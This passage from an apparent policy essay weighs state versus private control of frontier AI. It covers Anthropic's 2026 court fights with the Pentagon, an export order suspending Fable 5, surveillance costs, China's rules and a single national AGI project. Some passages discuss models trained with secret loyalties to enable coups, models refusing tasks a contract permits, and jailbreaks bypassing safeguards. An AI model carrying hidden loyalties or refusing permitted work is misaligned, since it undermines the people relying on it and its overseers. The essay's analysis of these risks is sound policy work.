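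- The existing contract didn't let Anthropic cut off the military suddenly, and the government then accepted the same conditions for ending a contract from OpenAI.
- A government that feared private companies with the power of nuclear weapons would have made rules for the whole industry, not punished the one company that had warned it most about the danger.

Wiblin also cites a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies limiting military use as to oppose it. The poll is evidence against the charge that Anthropic was defying the public, but the majority could be wrong about what an army needs.

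Ball and Wiblin have the better argument about what happened in February. The danger of depending on Anthropic justifies buying from someone else, but not stopping a company that makes brakes for army trucks from using Claude to run its payroll. However, their solution works only if a competitor is willing to sell without Anthropic's two restrictions. If every leading laboratory insisted on them, the companies together would have the veto the department feared. Congress could avoid this by deciding how far the military may use AI for surveillance and killing.

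### Two laws and two courts

According to the law firm Jones Walker, the department sent Anthropic two designation letters on the same day, under different laws. One law covers only military procurement. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a federal trial court in San Francisco, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The other, a 2018 law, covers purchases across the government, and challenges to designations under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The table lists the main rulings of 2026.

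| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the two orders and the first designation |
| 8 April | Washington | Refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Found for Anthropic on most claims and approved a permanent block |
| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

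In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system. Nothing in the law let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department also hadn't shown that it considered milder measures, as the law requires. It wrote its justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

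Lin didn't order the department to use Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The judges in Washington, by contrast, weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That was in April. In September the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but they thought the law depended on the company's actions rather than its motives.

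In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which gives this fear some support. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and military users had a different version with fewer safeguards. The department could also test each new model before using it, but a test might miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as combat.

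Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her reading seems better, because Anthropic, unlike a saboteur hiding what he has done, had told the department exactly which uses it refused to allow. Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

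The two sides were still in court in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

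For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but other agencies may still use it, and so may contractors in their other work. Anthropic survived, and its record share sale suggests that investors weren't too worried. But over a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and it told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller company might have given in before its case reached a judge.

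### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered it not to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

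The order cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find. We should treat this account with some caution because Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. But without details in the order, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had found something worse.

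A short suspension might have been sensible if officials really feared a wave of cyberattacks, but nationality was a poor criterion. The order itself would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a Canadian nurse. Officials probably used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access, because they were the quickest power available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

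A company has fewer ways to fight an export order than a procurement decision. The main export-control law exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic won part of its San Francisco case under that statute. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, but Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, and the models were available again at the end of the month.

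### What the government can compel or take

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders that are necessary for national defence, and to fill them before anyone else's. For example, a factory that makes ventilators for hospitals can't refuse to make them for the government. A person who deliberately disobeys can be fined up to $10,000 or jailed for up to a year, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order.

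Hegseth's threat went further, because he wanted Anthropic to change its terms. The Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a supplier refuse if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a Claude retrained to help with any lawful task would be a different product. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had already written special terms for the military, so the terms were negotiable. No court has ruled on these arguments, because the Pentagon never carried out the threat.

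The original act of 1950 also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. President Truman didn't use it when he seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. His lawyers considered the procedure too slow, so he relied on his general powers as president. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

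A president who seized an AI laboratory today without a new law would face the same objection. But *Youngstown* offers less protection against milder measures. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order to federal agencies, and this was the claim it lost in San Francisco. Lin held that the company hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked the power to tell agencies what to stop buying. *Youngstown* also doesn't stop Congress from authorising a takeover if it provides compensation.

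Whether the US government must compensate an owner depends on what it does with the property. In 1943 it seized coal mines to end a strike, and the Supreme Court later made it pay one owner for losses during the months it was in charge. But in 1942 it had ordered gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could move to more useful mines. The owners sued, and in 1958 the court held that the government owed them nothing because it hadn't taken the mines for its own use. The court has also treated trade secrets as property, so an order to hand over a model's weights would probably require payment. Oversight is therefore much cheaper than nationalisation, since a government may have to pay for a model it wants to use but may owe nothing if it only wants to stop it.

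### Leverage through shares

The government can avoid many of these limits if a company agrees to give it power. In 2025, Japan's Nippon Steel needed the president's approval on national-security grounds to buy U.S. Steel. Trump approved the purchase in return for a golden share, which lets him block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing a plant early. That September, U.S. Steel reportedly kept its Illinois plant running because the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use this power.

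The government has far less formal power at Intel. It received its 9.9% stake in August 2025 in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly in grants it had already promised. It has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most questions. But two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the chief executive has reason to consider the president's wishes even without a shareholders' vote.

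A golden share in an AI company could be harder to challenge than the measures against Anthropic. Lin was able to compare the designation with a definition and a procedure set by Congress. But if a company had signed an agreement letting the president veto any new model, the president might not have to give a reason, and the company would have trouble objecting to a power it had granted. Any public stake in AI companies would be safer if the agreement listed the decisions the government could block and required the government to publish its reasons.

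### What would it cost to watch everyone?

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel tries to estimate how cheap the surveillance Anthropic refused to allow could become. He assumes that the United States has 100 million security cameras and that an AI model examines one picture from each of them every ten seconds. Each picture takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model processes data, and a good open-weight model costs $0.10 per million tokens. The calculation goes like this:

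1. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies about 3.15 million pictures.
2. At 1,000 tokens per picture, that is 3.15 billion tokens per camera, which cost $315.
3. For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

This covers only the cost of reading the pictures. The government would also have to collect them, store the results and pay people to act on those results. A person walking quickly could cross a camera's narrow field of view between two pictures. But software could skip pictures in which nothing had changed, which would save a lot of money at night.

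Patel then assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Yearly fall in price | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2028 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $3 million |
| Threefold | $31.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $390 million |
| Twofold | $31.5 billion | $7.9 billion | $2 billion |

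Prices have fallen at least as fast as he assumes. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cheapest model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall of about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. But these figures come from tests of written answers rather than camera footage. The earliest models in these comparisons were also much larger than they needed to be, and companies can shrink a model only so far before it stops working.

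We can roughly estimate how far the cost could fall with recent hardware. Suppose a very small model, with a billion parameters, could describe a street scene well enough. Reading all the pictures would then keep about 50,000 leading AI chips busy all year. At $30,000 each, spread over four years, the chips would cost about $375 million a year, and electricity would add perhaps $50 million. So the first two years of Patel's forecast look possible. But his assumption implies a cost of about $3 million by 2030, far less than the electricity alone, so it would require much more efficient chips or models.

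His conclusion doesn't depend on the tenfold rate, though. American intelligence agencies spend around $100 billion a year, so they could afford the programme within a few years even if prices only halved annually.

The law is a bigger obstacle to mass surveillance than the price. Americans have some constitutional protection for data they share with a third party, such as a phone company, although Patel writes that they have none. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone-location records. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to record the movements of almost everyone in the city. A national camera network would probably face similar challenges, but people can't sue over a programme they don't know about. As Patel notes, the National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone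 records for years under a law that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. A contract for "all lawful uses" would have allowed whatever the government's own lawyers considered lawful.

### What China has used its controls for

China has built a system of controls specifically for AI. Since August 2023, rules for companies offering generative AI to the public have banned content that threatens state power and required services to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. Under a technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should.

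Some of China's rules protect users. Apps must let people turn off personalised recommendations, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. The rules also cover discrimination, privacy and stolen trade secrets. But the same system makes chatbots refuse to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can't choose a more candid competitor, because every registered service follows the same rules.

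The controls have done less to prevent dangerous misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated misleading Chinese government claims about four times as often as the American ones. The centre is part of a rival government, and Chinese officials may have become stricter since. But we would expect these results if the regulator cared more about political speech than about hackers. China's official guidance does discuss the loss of control over AI, though mostly as voluntary advice.

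Beijing also uses small shareholdings to influence companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. As with U.S. Steel, the state gained far more influence than an investment of that size would normally bring. ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots.

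### Would a law written for AI be safer?

China's record supports Patel's fear that officials would misuse a law written for AI. Chinese regulators built a system for inspecting models and used it for censorship.

The reply is that American officials easily found powers to use without such a law. Clear statutes could restrain them better by specifying what they must prove, to whom and how quickly. Anthropic took this view when it lost Fable 5, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

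The American cases mostly support this reply. Lin could strike down the first designation partly because Congress had defined a supply-chain risk and required officials to consider milder measures. The second law is worded more vaguely. It covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority in Washington read that phrase to include ordinary design choices. Export controls gave officials the most freedom, which they used to withdraw a product worldwide without publishing a reason.

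A new law would have to define danger clearly and stop officials from using the older powers for the same purpose. Otherwise it would only add to those powers. Anthropic's draft bill would do this by letting only one department seek to halt a model, with a judge's approval. The courts would also have to act faster. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first ruling against the February orders, longer than Fable was offline. Patel points out that no AI law would stop a president from delaying permits for a company's power supply or starting an antitrust investigation.

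China's rules are quite specific, but they bind companies more than officials, and no independent court can overrule the Communist Party. American courts partly restrained the government in 2026, but a broad law from Congress would make that harder. A statute that let officials act against any AI company they considered a threat to national security could have made much of what Hegseth did in February lawful.

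## One state project or many private developers

The most complete form of state control would replace a country's competing laboratories with a single national project. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner's government-led joint venture is a more detailed version of this idea. The government might not have to buy a company. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She accepts that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

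The most useful comparison of the two arrangements is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI. Forethought expects that merging Western projects into one would affect how hard developers race, how well they protect their models from theft, and how much power a few people hold. Its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it is very uncertain.

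### Less racing at home, perhaps more abroad

A merger would remove the commercial competition that makes each laboratory hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could set one list of dangers that would require it to stop training, without worrying that a less careful company would ignore the list and take the lead.

A single state project would also have fewer chances for something to go wrong. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such failure would be 23%, compared with 5% for a single project that was equally likely to fail. But laboratories that train similar models in similar ways would probably make the same mistakes, so their combined risk would be lower than 23%. A single project with all their chips might also reach dangerous abilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

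Forethought doubts that merging a country's AI companies into a single project would improve safety much. Regulation could slow separate companies too, and competition sometimes helps safety by giving companies a reason to examine one another's models. Teams within a single project might also race one another. The United States set up its Livermore weapons laboratory in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, although both belonged to the same state programme.

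The effect on China is harder to predict. Suppose the American laboratories would build AGI in 24 months if they stayed separate, and China's would take 30. The United States could then spend up to six months on safety without losing its lead. If pooling chips cut the American time to 20 months, that margin would grow to ten months. But if China merged its own laboratories in response and finished in 25 months, the margin would shrink to five months, and both countries would build AGI sooner.

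Forethought thinks China would probably respond, and that bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas might slow the American project. Even a larger lead might not result in more caution, because a government that had persuaded Congress to pay for a race against China would find it politically difficult to stop a few months from the finish.

### A better-defended and more tempting target

The research institute RAND grades the security of AI models from level 1 to level 5. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company then met level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, let alone the higher levels needed to stop a capable state. Companies have improved since, but in November 2026 Anthropic was still delaying a model, partly to better protect the model's weights.

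A single project would have more money for security and closer help from intelligence agencies, but it would also attract more attacks. Suppose each of three companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 27%. If a merged project halved the chance that an attempt succeeded, and thieves made no more attempts than they had against one company, the risk would fall to 5%. About six times as many attempts would bring it back to 27%. A determined intelligence service might well make that many, since the project would hold the country's only frontier model.

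A single project may also be so large that it has as many employees to bribe and buildings to break into as several smaller ones. Forethought therefore expects a merger to improve security more against ordinary criminals and small states than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

The government could also secure several companies without merging them, either by protecting them itself or by requiring high security of any company that trains frontier models. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this would fail, though it admits it has no special expertise in security. If officials could protect only one site well enough to keep out a foreign state, the case for a single project would be much stronger.

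### If a rival cannot steal the model

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that good security would create a different danger, an attack by a rival. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If a rival could steal the American model, it might keep pace, and the project would fail to secure a lead. But security that prevented theft might lead the rival to attack the data centres before the model was ready, because an AI that could disable its nuclear forces would leave it defenceless. Tight security could also make an attack easier, since it would probably concentrate the project in a few places.

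Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this dilemma, and each undermines the case for racing:

- Rival governments might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The project might stay secret. This is unlikely, because spies could watch its electricity use, its suppliers and the movements of its researchers.
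- Rivals might think they could still win. But then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Iran has already used drones to attack data centres (Clancy and Naugle, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, more likely to turn into a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They expect a state that tries to dominate others with AI to face spying, then cyberattacks on its training runs, and eventually strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, an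 American Manhattan Project for AI would invite such sabotage because China would not wait for it to succeed.

For this kind of deterrence to work, each side must know what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a training run that produces a decisive weapon may look like one that produces a model for routine office work such as accounting. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

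These objections also apply to private developers. If a private American company were about to build something that could disable China's nuclear forces, Beijing would have good reason to fear it, particularly since Washington might take the company over. A government project would be more alarming mainly because it would signal a military purpose. A private company might also seem less threatening if it sold to foreigners, though such sales would not reassure a government that feared for its survival.

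Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is possible. In their illustrative example, two countries that both hold back get a payoff of 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back therefore has the higher average payoff if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

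The result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at only 2. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect even the winner to face a high risk of war, of losing control of its AI, or of a coup at home. If winning alone were worth 9, a country would hold back only if it were more than 50% confident that its rival would too. If it were worth 12, the country would race whatever its rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The main difficulty may be persuading governments that winning is worth so little.

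The countries would also have to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Hastings-Woodhouse is less confident, because inspectors in a data centre would find no physical evidence of whether a computation was allowed. She wants work on chips that block forbidden computations, and reports estimates that developing them would take between 18 months and several years. Her view seems more realistic, since private companies are already building frontier models for ordinary customers.

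Belfield proposes sharing the project instead of cancelling it. The United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership that would start with a pilot project, absorb the remaining frontier developers and then seek agreements with adversaries. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines similar arrangements between governments. But an alliance that excluded China could frighten Beijing as much as an American project would, and adding governments would increase the number of people who could leak the project's secrets.

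### Taking power without followers

Even a project that never lost control of its AI or provoked a war could threaten the country that built it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers must follow their orders, and officials must keep the government running. Obedient AI could do this work instead, leaving soldiers and officials unable to stop a coup by refusing to take part.

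South Korea shows how much refusing orders can matter. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and commanders didn't carry out orders to drag lawmakers from the building. Within about three hours, lawmakers had voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. If obedient machines had surrounded the building, the lawmakers might never have got inside to vote.

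Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could help a small group take power:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him.
- Someone at an AI developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, which would take effect after the armed forces had adopted it.
- A few people could keep for themselves an AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

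A single project would make all three easier. With no competitor selling a similar model, its leaders could keep the best version for themselves. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a hidden loyalty. A president would also have only one group of managers to control, and they would probably already work closely with his staff.

Having several companies protects better against a chief executive whose model is secretly loyal to him than against a president. Rivals can test the chief executive's model, and the army can buy from more than one supplier. But a president needs only one company to agree, as OpenAI did after Anthropic refused the Department of War. Anthropic's refusal still made the dispute public and gave a court something to rule on, whereas an official who refused inside a secret project might simply lose his job.

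Forethought suggests ways to limit the power of a single project. The project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then give several private companies models nearly as good as its best to adapt and sell. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought still worries that the project might ignore these limits once it had enormous power. A private company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a competitor, but the leaders of a state monopoly could stop selling access whenever they wanted.

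Supporters of a merger can answer that losing control of AI is a greater danger than a coup. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and many people put it much higher. Suppose a merger would cut this risk by a quarter but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%. If someone thinks the risk of losing control is 8%, the merger would cut it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it adds to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks the risk is 40% would expect a cut of ten points and should favour the merger. People who agree about a merger's effects could therefore disagree about whether to support it, because they start with different estimates of the risk of losing control.

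### When a company is the danger

Keeping AI in private hands could also leave a few people with too much power. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects governments to rely increasingly on AI to protect them from other AI. Auditors may need AI to detect fraud, and police may need it to stop murders by drone. This works as long as several companies have similar models. If one company got far ahead, Cotra argues, only its own AI might be good enough to check what the company was doing.

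The company could then sell the government a model secretly loyal to its chief executive. Or it could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened the US military. It wouldn't need Yoon's soldiers or even many employees. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme case, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI, whether a company's or a state's, becomes a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it.

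Keeping several companies closely matched would reduce this danger, but Cotra notes that a closer race leaves them less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Outsiders would check that they complied.

The rule on sales would stop a company from secretly getting far ahead, but it would also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos to anyone who wanted it or stop using it, instead of holding it back for four months. A better version might give access first to inspectors, government defenders and trusted competitors. Under a similar idea from Forethought, the leader would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power also counts better methods. If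 it grew tenfold a year, rivals would never be more than about a year behind.

Training models to obey the law would help restrain presidents as well as company executives, as long as the law was clear. Where surveillance law is ambiguous, for example, a model that followed the government's own reading of it would be a weak check on the government.

### Could a single project be made safe?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features, several based on existing institutions, to reduce the danger if the government merges the laboratories. She takes no position on whether it should do so.

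| Feature | What it would do | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reporting | Staff report regularly, whenever training grows by a set amount, and whenever a dangerous ability appears | CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent warnings to the president |
| Emergency pauses | Any technical employee can halt a training run, but longer halts need senior approval | Toyota workers who can stop the production line |
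| A board with legal powers | Civilian experts approve or forbid larger training runs and new uses of a model | The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Audits and risk estimates | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | The special inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction |
| Crisis planning | A separate office tracks foreign AI and prepares for theft, threats of war and a coup from within | The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
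| Verification research | Scientists develop ways to check that countries obey a limit on AI | A 1988 US-Soviet experiment on monitoring nuclear tests |
| A plan for automated research | The project limits how much AI may speed up its own development | None |

The board would have to approve a model before and after its basic training, before staff used it for research, and whenever it gained more access to computers or data. At each point, the engineers would present evidence that it was safe to continue, and a large majority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet produce complete evidence of this kind for much more capable models, so following her rules would mean long delays. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

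She wants the crisis office to be separate from the people building the AI, who would have a reason to exaggerate China's progress. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious.

These rules are sensible, but they would do more to restrain engineers than to restrain a president. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her report, and the board she proposes would judge only technical safety, not how the government used the AI. If the president could dismiss its members, as Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner in 2025, even its technical judgments might not be independent. Congress could also apply most of these rules to private laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a common list of dangers that stop training an advantage of a single project, but the law could require every company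 to follow such a list.

### Will capability stay spread out?

Much of this argument depends on whether one developer will get far ahead of the others. So far none has done so for long. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. The leader has also changed often. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point between March 2024 and March 2025.

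Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models overall. In late 2024 it had put that lag at about a year, so the estimates depend partly on the method and period. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. These estimates cover only released models, so a laboratory that keeps a stronger model for its own use, as Anthropic did with Mythos, may be further ahead than public rankings suggest.

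AI that does AI research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times faster. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. The second company is still three months behind, but its AI may be far less capable. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, Amodei once wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way.

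Current evidence suggests a much smaller effect. METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old pace. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that if AI did all the research on AI software, there was about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of progress into less than one. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. Their estimates rest on a model with many uncertain inputs and a good deal of judgment.

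The main doubt is whether research would run short of chips for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this with data from four AI companies in 2025. They found that extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power under one method, but hardly helped at all under another. If the second result is right, a company could run a million AI researchers and still have most of them waiting for chips.

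Rivals could also catch up by hiring a leader's staff or through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs, as Chinese companies have allegedly done. Forethought points out that if selling AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two developers. But catching up takes time, and a company could prevent distillation altogether by keeping its best model secret.

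Katzke and Futerman also raise a problem for people who want a state project because they expect a decisive lead. If AI improves gradually, other countries will have time to copy or steal the technology or attack the project, so no lead is likely to become decisive. A decisive lead probably requires very rapid improvement, which would also leave scientists the least time to learn how to control what they had built.

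The table shows what three possible outcomes would mean for each position in the dispute.

| Outcome | State control | Market control | Private development under public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gets far ahead | The state has a strong reason to take charge, but its leaders would gain the same dangerous power | Competition no longer restrains the leader, and even Patel would not accept a private company in this position | Inspectors must be able to stop the leader early or make it share access |
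| A few developers stay close | A merger would concentrate power that is now divided | Customers and the army can choose between suppliers, but outsiders still bear the risks | There are few enough companies to inspect and enough to compare |
| Many companies and countries catch up | Owning one laboratory controls very little | Nobody can easily dominate, but anyone may be able to cause great harm | Rules for large companies miss people who download a model and alter it |

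Governments may have to choose before they know which outcome to expect. A country that starts with several companies can still merge them later, whereas breaking up a state project that controlled the army's AI might require the consent of the people running it. This is a reason to delay starting a state project, but if one company got far enough ahead in the meantime, it could become too powerful for the government to take over.

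Libertarians and others who fear concentrated power should hope that capability stays spread out, but that means accepting more misuse. If open-weight models stay about three months behind the leading models, safeguards on the leading models will keep a dangerous ability from the public for only about that long. That may be enough time to repair the most important software, since one company's fix can protect millions of computers, but it is too short to develop a vaccine against a new virus, test it and give it to billions of people.
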